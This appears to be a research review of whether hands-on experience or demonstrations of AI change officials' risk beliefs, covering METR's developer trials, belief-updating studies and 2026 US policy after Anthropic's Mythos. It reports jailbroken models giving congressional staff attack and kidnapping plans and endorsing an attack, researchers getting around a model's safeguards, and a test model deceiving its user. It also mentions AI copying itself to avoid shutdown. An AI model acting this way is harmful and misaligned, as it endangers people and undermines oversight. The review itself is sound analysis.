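The worked example roughly shows how much each explanation can account for. If the official gave the campaign group's warning only half the weight it deserved, her estimate would rise to 11.2% instead of 12.5%, so the bias would lower it by about one percentage point. Her own trial would leave her estimate more than 50 points higher than the warning would. Nearly all of that difference is reasonable, because the warning contained so little evidence. If she gave half weight to a colleague's equally good trial, or to a forecaster whose warnings were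 just as reliable, her estimate would rise to 31% instead of 64%, and the bias would account for the whole difference.

Half weight is only a rough guess. Conlon and colleagues found discounts of 41% to 87% in Chennai and 17% online, so the true error could be larger or much smaller. Vividness probably has little effect on what experts believe about AI's abilities, although it may affect how much people without settled opinions care about a risk. An official who is unmoved by a campaigner's warning is probably reasoning well, but she is probably making a mistake if she also dismisses an independent tester's full report because she didn't see the test herself.

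## When does direct experience of AI mislead people or leave their views of risk unchanged?

In the first half of 2025, the AI evaluator METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use it had taken 19% longer (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

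The developers were in an unusually good position to judge. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, picked the tasks themselves and could use any AI tools they liked. Few officials will get such a thorough hands-on trial.

### What the developers could not see

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table converts everyone's answers into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

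| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

After months of use, the developers' estimate had moved by only four minutes, when it should have moved by 43. The outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, so the trial doesn't support relying on forecasts instead.

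The developers were fairly good at judging how hard the tasks were. The times they predicted for individual tasks correlated well with the times they took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). That knowledge is supposed to make a demonstration in an expert's own field informative, but they were still wrong about what AI contributed. Doing each task only once helps explain the mistake, because someone who finishes a job in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Walter Porter had the same difficulty when he estimated how much he had gained from his demonstration farm.

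Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time, though Becker and colleagues could not establish whether they did.

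The study had so few developers that the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The projects were also large and old, with strict quality standards, and AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that the same tools might well save time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

### A trial that developers avoided

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial of newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both results are statistically consistent with no effect, but METR thinks AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest.

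METR's reason is that the developers had become too reluctant to work without AI to be good subjects. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

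Some of this had started in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer could accept that AI had slowed them down a few months before, but found it "much much harder to believe" that newer models would. The developer may well be right, but those in the first trial would have said the same about the tools they were using then.

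People's impressions of AI's effect have since become much more favourable, but they may still be unreliable. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers could be true. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a lot of time on something that may not have been worth a week. But METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

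METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected their impressions because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, a written result influenced them in a way that their own experience had not, the opposite of what advocates of demonstrations would expect. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful in their work.

### An algorithm for a boss

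The strongest evidence against the claim comes from an experiment in which people changed their minds after reading about AI but not after experiencing it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to receive their tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that having an algorithm as a boss significantly affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance but, weeks later, had not changed their views on whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing, welfare and education. This was true whether their experience had been good or bad.

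The researchers also gave participants expert commentary on how AI might affect society, and this did shift the opinions they reported days later. Workers who had been sceptical became more supportive after reading that AI could make decisions more accurate and consistent. Reading about risks such as racial bias made people less supportive.

For ordinary workers, this refutes the idea that only experience persuades. But the experience and the commentary were evidence about different things. A worker who finds an algorithm's instructions clear, or infuriating, has learned almost nothing about whether a different algorithm would treat suspects fairly, and is right to leave their opinion of police algorithms unchanged. The commentary was about accuracy and bias, which bear directly on that opinion. A fairer comparison would let some people watch an algorithm decide real welfare cases and give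 others a written account of how well it decides them.

The result is also weak evidence about experts. Most of the workers probably had no settled view of AI in government, much like the newcomers at Harvard who readily changed their views after one evening's discussion. The results concern support for policies, not beliefs about what AI can do. Being assigned tasks by an algorithm is also a much simpler experience of AI than an official has when a model finds flaws in their own software.

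Information does not always change people's views on policy either. *Rage Against the Machine*, a working paper on people's reactions to generative AI, cites a series of studies by Zhang in which reading about automation changed people's factual beliefs about its risks but not the policies they wanted.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, gave people direct experience of a more capable system. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults, who all did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

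Researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more hostile to AI. Instead, the people who used it were no more worried about their jobs than those who did not. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policies, perhaps because they expected AI to be good for them but bad for other people.

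So hands-on use can change beliefs about risk, and here it reduced concern, though it probably should not have. ChatGPT could improve an email whether or not AI will one day be dangerous, so a pleasant half-hour with it is very weak evidence about the threat to humanity. People may have let their general liking for the tool influence their answers about risk. Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so the effect might also be different for people who had never tried it.

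The participants were members of the public using a model that is now more than three years old, for tasks it was likely to do well. A biologist who watched a current model solve a difficult virology problem might well become more worried. But campaigners can't assume that using AI will make people take its dangers more seriously, and companies have little reason to fear that free trials will have that effect.

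### Demonstrations that surprise nobody

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, doubts that campaigners could win over many of the people who disagree with him by demonstrating a more alarming task. Suppose someone shows a sceptic a model that deceives its user during a test. The sceptic reads the model's instructions, looks at how it was trained, and replies that of course it behaved that way. Since nothing bad or surprising happened, the sceptic sees no reason to think differently about AI.

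A sceptic who really did expect the deception is right not to change their views after seeing it. If it was 95% likely whether or not AI is dangerous, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it isn't evidence either way. But what a program does usually looks obvious once somebody has explained it, so people can sincerely believe they would have predicted something they would not have. Asking them to write down a prediction first would show whether they expected it. The economics professor who bet that no AI would soon get an A in his exam had put his prediction on record, so when GPT-4 did well he could not say he had expected it.

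Byrnes also points out that people are optimistic about AI for different reasons. Some expect AI systems to behave well. Others think nobody would be stupid enough to run an AI that could kill large numbers of people, or that a government would stop anyone who tried. A model that misbehaves in a test is evidence against the first belief but not the second, and it is hard to imagine a safe demonstration that would provide evidence against the second.

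Critics reply that many sceptics doubt what AI can do, and change their minds when they see it. One critic compares them to someone who has never seen a gun and can't believe that such a small piece of metal could hurt anyone from a distance. Diagrams and chemistry don't convince him, but he believes it when he sees a bullet hit an apple. Knuth's reaction to Claude's solution suggests that this happens with AI too. But the same demonstration wouldn't change the mind of someone who already knows that guns work and trusts that nobody will fire one into a crowd.

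Byrnes is probably right about many of the people who have thought longest about AI risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration already expected AI to become very capable, so another impressive ability would not have surprised them. But his argument is too pessimistic if it means that no demonstration could change their minds. They had said they would be alarmed by a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which they thought unlikely. A demonstration might change such people's minds if it shows something they have already said is unlikely.

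### From a capability to a risk

Even a demonstration that surprises its audience may have a modest effect on their estimate of a disaster. In the worked example, our official's belief that AI can reliably find serious flaws rose from 10% to 64% after she tested a model herself. Suppose she also thinks that the chance of a disastrous attack in the coming year is 1.5% if AI has this ability and 0.3% if it does not. These figures are illustrative, and come from the biosecurity specialists' estimates of a different danger, a major epidemic. To get her overall estimate, we weight each figure by how likely she thinks it is to apply:

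before the test: 0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.42%

after the test: 0.64 × 1.5% + 0.36 × 0.3% = 1.07%

Her belief in the capability rose by 54 percentage points, but her estimate of the risk rose by only about two-thirds of a point. Even if she became certain of the capability, she would put the risk at only 1.5%. The test had a likelihood ratio of 16 for the claim that AI can find serious flaws, but only about 2.6 for the claim that a disaster will happen.

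How much her estimate changes depends mainly on what she thinks the capability would lead to, and she did not learn this from the test. In each row below, the risk without the capability is 0.3%.

| What she expects if AI has the capability | Yearly risk in that case | Her estimate before | Her estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards cancel all of the added danger | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
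| Safeguards cancel most of it | 0.5% | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| Attackers gain a moderate advantage | 1.5% | 0.42% | 1.07% |
| Defenders cannot keep up | 10% | 1.27% | 6.51% |

Officials in the first and last rows could watch the same test, agree completely about what the model did, and leave with estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Narrowing that gap would require evidence about attackers and safeguards.

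A researcher who asked our official only about disasters might report that the test had barely changed her views, while one who asked only about capabilities would think it had changed them greatly.

The rise from 0.42% to 1.07% may still be important. It multiplies the risk by about two and a half, and if the disaster would kill 100,000 people, it adds about 650 expected deaths a year, which could justify expensive precautions.

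### Agreeing about today and disagreeing about 2030

That calculation covers a single year. For later years, the official also needs to estimate how fast AI will improve, and people can disagree widely about that. Anthropic surveyed its employees and the US public about when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled expert. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but employees were more than twice as likely to expect it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

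Employees also expected AI to be able to do more of their own work. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, they expected on average that it could do 75% by 2030, while working members of the public expected 28%. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth rate for the US economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the employees. Even the lower figure is well above normal US growth, so the public also expected AI to advance.

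Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups.

Some of the disagreement may be about the present after all. People can agree that AI can do a task and still disagree about how much time it saves, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap in implied growth. Anthropic's employees reported much larger savings than other workers did. They may be right, since they use the newest models every day and have had more practice. But the developers in METR's study got this kind of estimate wrong, and neither group in the survey had a randomized, timed comparison to check its estimates against.

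Public expectations can also shift quickly. When pollsters put the same questions to 7,613 US adults in late September, a month after the first survey, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The survey doesn't show why. A presenter who wanted to inform people's expectations could show how much has changed by running the same task on last year's model and this year's. The audience would still have to decide whether the next four years will look like the past year.

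## What happened when officials were shown AI at work?

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a closed session where they could question AI models that had no safeguards against dangerous requests. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress. He told reporters that the model took less than three seconds to suggest where to find a member.

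In the same month, senior officials in the Trump administration became much more worried about AI, and within weeks they were planning to review new models before release. These officials were a different group from the legislators who had tried AI for themselves, and they seem to have relied mostly on other people's reports. Those legislators had passed no law on the most capable models by the autumn.

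### Demonstrations for legislators

CivAI, a non-profit, tailors its live demonstrations of AI software to the officials watching. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a 2025 event for legislative staff in Sacramento. CivAI's founders, two software engineers, used publicly available tools to produce fraudulent emails, deepfakes and invented news stories about real people. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, let them copy his voice and face. He called the results "strikingly accurate" and described the presentation as a wake-up call about how far regulation was falling behind.

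Lowenthal is well placed to judge whether a recording sounds like him. But he may already have wanted more regulation, since he is a technology entrepreneur who sits on the Assembly's privacy committee and volunteered to take part. CivAI doesn't recommend policies, and he drew the conclusion about regulation himself.

In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group seeking legislation, brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building. Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that designed viruses, faked audio and gave false locations for drones. The group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) expresses confidence that the event would help motivate Congress to pass a law, but quotes nobody who attended.

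NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the Department of Homeland Security, put on the session that Garbarino attended. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report of it. NCITE also gave reporters research in which people asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them produced a plan. Representatives August Pfluger and Andy Ogles both reacted to the session. Pfluger called what he had seen "really scary", and Ogles was struck by how easily anyone could get such tools.

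NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations where members, their staff and other federal employees could type their own requests. One staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack and then asked whether to carry it out, and the model's answer was yes. NCITE (2026) reports that another staffer called this "a real wake-up call", and that Representative Don Bacon had not known such models existed. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said that "seeing is believing" and that a briefing or a piece of paper could not replace typing the question yourself.

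Two strengths of these sessions were that the audience chose many of the requests and that the comparison of two models showed what the safeguards did. But Bacon could have learned from one sentence in a briefing that unrestricted models exist. Most legislators also can't tell whether a plan for an attack would work. In Active Site's trial, AI gave beginners little help in the laboratory, so fluent instructions may not make someone capable. Garbarino was probably better able to judge the answer to his question, since he knows where members of Congress spend their time.

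None of these accounts mentions anyone asking the audience what they believed before and after. The reactions come from people willing to talk to a reporter or the organiser, and unimpressed legislators had little reason to do so. NCITE says lawmakers were so shocked and impressed in April that they asked for the second event. That shows interest, but not which beliefs changed or whether the change lasted.

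### Emails to 7,300 legislators

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on legislators tested emails about AI rather than a demonstration. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages, all with an invitation to a webinar about AI. Some messages contained a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others contained neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only described the think tank.

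Legislators who received a story were about 30% more likely to engage than those who received the control message, and expert information had about the same effect. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, about 13% of those who received a story would have. Messages about social and ethical effects attracted as much interest as messages about the economy and competition with China.

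Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance, all of which measure attention. A legislator who clicked may have kept the same opinion, and one who ignored the email may already have been worried about AI. Still, plain facts attracted as much attention as stories, which is some evidence against the view that officials ignore written information and need something vivid. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, so they may be the ones to approach.

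### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let millions of people, including many officials, try a capable AI system themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before the release, with answers from 504 a year later.

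| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Thought so, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Thought so, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

These are large changes for one year, and they cover beliefs about the future as well as policy. But the officials were also exposed to AI news during that year, as several other powerful systems came out and public concern rose. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out these influences.

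There is also some reason to doubt that using ChatGPT worried the officials. In the British experiment, using it made people less worried about AI's dangers. Officials may react differently from the public, and half an hour of office tasks may not affect people the way a year of experience does. Still, if hands-on use had been the main influence, we might have expected the officials to become less worried.

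### The White House before Mythos

The clearest change at the federal level came in 2026, after the Trump administration had spent a year dismissing warnings about AI. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to share the results of their safety tests. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, collects these remarks and notes that officials also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

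The administration took a similarly light approach to legislation. In spring 2026 Trump was urging Congress to override the states' AI laws and add some protection for children.

### From the announcement to the export controls

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They could act quickly because Anthropic had already been discussing the model's abilities with the government. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks those discussions led to the meeting.

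Vance grew more concerned after a White House briefing. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) report in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that he then held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. He warned them that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and said, "We all need to work together on this." On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

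By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, and CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said companies should release models only once they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, points out that this approach closely resembled the policies the administration had scrapped.

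Other officials quickly distanced themselves from Hassett's comparison. On 21 May, Trump postponed an executive order while executives were travelling to Washington to see him sign it. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes last-minute calls to Trump from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

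The government took its strongest measure ten days later. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, and researchers at Amazon found a way around them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they told him to speak to Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

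The government eased the controls on 26 June and lifted them four days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises these abrupt changes but agrees that the administration was regulating AI in a way it had indicated it would not.

### Who had seen the model?

Few of the people who made these decisions are known to have used Mythos or watched it at work.

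| Official or agency | Reported source of information | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its own use of Mythos | Pressed for emergency export controls |
| JD Vance | A White House briefing | Warned the heads of AI companies |
| Scott Bessent | Talks with Anthropic and, in June, a call from Amazon's chief executive | Warned the banks and pressed for government review |
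| Susie Wiles | Bessent's concerns and a meeting with Amodei | Reopened contact with Anthropic and backed voluntary review |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Another company's account of a test | Imposed the export controls |
| David Sacks | Progress in AI coding, by his own account | Took Mythos seriously but opposed the draft order |
| Donald Trump | Advisers and calls from executives | Postponed the order, then signed a weaker one |

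The table may be missing some demonstrations because most of these accounts rely on unnamed officials. The briefing that alarmed Vance, for example, could have included a demonstration. Trump, at least, does not seem to have followed the early discussions closely. When reporters asked him about the meeting with Amodei, he replied, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

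The NSA is the agency most likely to have changed its position because of direct experience. It used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and Anthropic also ran tests with intelligence agencies on classified systems. But the NSA had another reason to want controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA may have lost trust in Anthropic without changing its opinion of the model, although it would presumably have cared less about who had access to a weak model.

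The other officials had mostly heard about the results of tests that other people had run. Bessent's secondhand evidence was better than it sounds, because Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Jassy had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in its product. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and that other available models could provide the same help, but did not persuade the administration. The controls applied only to Anthropic's models, although Jassy had said he was worried about every company's most capable models.

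This gives some support to the weak form of the claim about demonstrations. Officials who had dismissed years of forecasts and arguments took notice when they heard what a particular model had done. But the forecasts and the reports were about different things. Sacks and Vance had mainly mocked broad fears about AI and the regulation that might follow, whereas Mythos raised an immediate question about cyberattacks. They could change their minds about cyberattacks without reconsidering their view of the broader fears.

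Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in 2025, but he said on his podcast that its warning about Mythos was "more on the real side". Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, quote him as reasoning that models that get better at coding should also get better at finding bugs, then vulnerabilities, then ways to combine them into an attack. He was arguing from a trend and did not mention having seen Mythos do any of this.

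### What else changed in those months?

Policy can change without anyone changing their mind if different people start making the decisions. Sacks stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was preparing to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how influence passed to Bessent, Wiles and Lutnick. Bessent's job gave him reason to worry about attacks on banks, and he might have pressed for more oversight in 2025 if he had been in charge of AI then. When Sacks intervened again in May, Trump put off the order.

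Some of the planning may also have started before Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* quotes one source who said a framework for testing the models government agencies use was already in preparation. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some on unreleased models.

Trump's supporters were also pressing him to act. In May more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also reports a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured such tests, though the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned it, campaigns on AI risk. Many voters were also angry about data centres. A politician could respond to these pressures without any view on what Mythos can do.

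The government's feud with Anthropic may also have affected how officials responded to Mythos. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. If officials had acted only on their beliefs about AI's abilities, they should have treated similarly capable models alike. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good as Mythos at finding flaws, but Kahn reports that the government paid less attention to who could use it. The difference shrank in June, when OpenAI limited the release of its next models, reportedly at the government's request.

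### Did Anthropic gain from the alarm?

Some people in the government thought Anthropic was using Mythos to repair its position. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quotes one official who said the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and that it was succeeding. Another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. A model that frightens people can also impress them, which could help Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Stenberg, who maintains the software curl, thought the hype was mainly marketing.

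Any interest Anthropic had in causing alarm is a reason to discount its own description of Mythos, but not other people's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated Mythos, called it a "step up" from earlier models and reported that it could exploit poorly defended systems. Sacks also took Anthropic's warning seriously, though he was one of the company's harshest critics and had no wish to help it. The alarm also hurt Anthropic, which lost its two best models to export controls for more than two weeks. That doesn't show that the company was sincere in April, because it may not have expected the controls.

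The controls also led Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, to demonstrate that a weaker Claude model could be used to take over a computer with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. He concluded that the government should improve defences and stop trying to police particular models.

### More worry, but no law

Senior officials' concern outlasted the export controls. In July, an incident at the AI company Hugging Face involved OpenAI's systems and hundreds of AI agents acting together, which reportedly made officials more afraid of models that operate outside human control. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes almost daily meetings between Wiles, Bessent and others about risks and safeguards. The frequency of these meetings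 suggests that they take the danger seriously.

Trump, however, was not persuaded. In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a proposal for an industry body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, and briefed senior officials on it. In response, White House and Treasury staff began to draft a plan for a new regulator. They stopped in August after Sacks, Zuckerberg and other executives telephoned Trump to object. This account comes from 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026), a Chinese report on an article in *Wired*.

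In September Amodei published a long essay calling for slower development, which the leaders of several rival companies supported. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said it had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Basu (2026) notes in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Rogers was running in a swing state, so voters may have influenced him too. If Rogers meant it, he changed his mind after a written warning. The essay reportedly irritated Trump's aides, and Trump dismissed the new warnings as talk of "things that won't happen".

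Congress did not act either. Members had proposed several competing bills, including one that would let the government place auditors inside AI companies and halt the development of catastrophically dangerous models, but none had enough votes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would call members back to vote on AI "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. He promised "steady hands" and no legislation after a meeting between Trump and technology executives on 29 September, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

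Many Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do, with proposals ranging from a special committee to a ban on superintelligence. They would have recognized the danger without NCITE's laptop demonstrations, which could not have helped them choose which bill to support.

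## How should officials be briefed on risks from frontier AI?

A talk to Brazilian mayors provides some of the best evidence that a briefing can change what governments do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance of doing so by 10 percentage points.

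These mayors heard a presenter describe some results and took home a printed summary, but saw no demonstration, so officials can evidently act on a plain account of the evidence. But the letters were cheap and easy to send, and some mayors may have acted because the talk reminded them about unpaid taxes. A briefing on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has to inform expensive decisions about things that may not have happened yet.

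### How officials read evidence

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave Brazilian officials the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the result, and further when the study was larger, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for specific errors in how people respond to evidence. They recruited 400 people through two development banks, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, then revised them after seeing some results. They responded more to results that were better than they had expected than to worse ones, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after seeing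 six studies, a typical participant would be overconfident, with a range for the true effect 31% narrower than it should be.

The evidence for both errors is mixed. Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news, and some of Vivalt and Coville's tests for neglect of precision were inconclusive. It is also unclear what counts as good news in a briefing on AI, since an official who wants to use a powerful model will welcome it, while one who fears attacks will not. Vivalt and Coville did find that people took more account of precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, a range of plausible values. In a briefing, "six of ten attempts" is therefore probably better than "60%, plus or minus 30 points".

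Officials may not notice that a test was badly designed. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 US local officials to choose between invented programmes backed by different evidence. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. Whether the evidence came from a randomised experiment or from focus groups made a difference of only 2.2 points, which could have been chance. Officials also rated studies with large effects as more trustworthy when nothing else about the studies differed. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, so other officials may be more careful. But a spectacular AI demonstration could plausibly also seem more trustworthy than its design justifies, so presenters shouldn't count on officials to correct for a weak test.

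Officials also find it hard to respond in proportion to the size of an effect. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes. The sample was 192 people, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Toma and Bell's estimates imply that doubling a programme's impact raised the amount officials would pay by only about 26%. The figure was about 50% when two programmes appeared side by side, and about 44% when a calculator gave the yearly cost per person helped. Some of the remaining shortfall from 100% may reflect what officials care about, but a simple change in layout made them much more sensitive to impact.

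Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested briefings inside a US state legislature. As an intern for a group of legislators concerned with veterans, he briefed 76 legislators individually, each on four bills picked at random from 16. They later sponsored 13.5% of the bills he had covered and 8.1% of the others. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and his briefings on it were critical. Among legislators he had not briefed on that bill, 93% voted for it, and a briefing reduced support by 17 points. Accurate information can therefore reduce support as well as increase it. However, the briefings mainly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, which widened divisions within the legislature.

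### Designing the demonstration

A demonstration should use a task from the official's own field, so that she can judge how hard it is. She may still misjudge what an attacker could do with the model, as the virologists misjudged the beginners in Active Site's trial.

The official should also choose or change the task, since a presenter who controls it can pick one on which the model happens to succeed. She still needs a record of every attempt, including the failures, because people often overlook results they cannot see, as Enke found.

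An independent body should run the test. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two US states, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate member of the public or professional lobbyists did. Independence therefore seems to make a presenter more persuasive as well as more reliable. Public institutes are the obvious candidates, but they are not fully independent because they need AI companies' permission to test unreleased models.

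A specialist should tell officials what to notice in a demonstration, just as the Indonesian seaweed farmers needed someone to point out what mattered in their own harvests. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used several models to look for weaknesses in a cloud system, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. It cost less than £150 and took five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the steps but found them unintuitive, so a minister watching without help would probably miss what was impressive.

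Stanford HAI suggests three questions that the specialist could answer: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? If a model finds one flaw, that supports the claim that it can find flaws of that kind, but not that it can shut down a hospital. The specialist should write down the answers before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust the explanation to fit the results.

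### Adding a forecast

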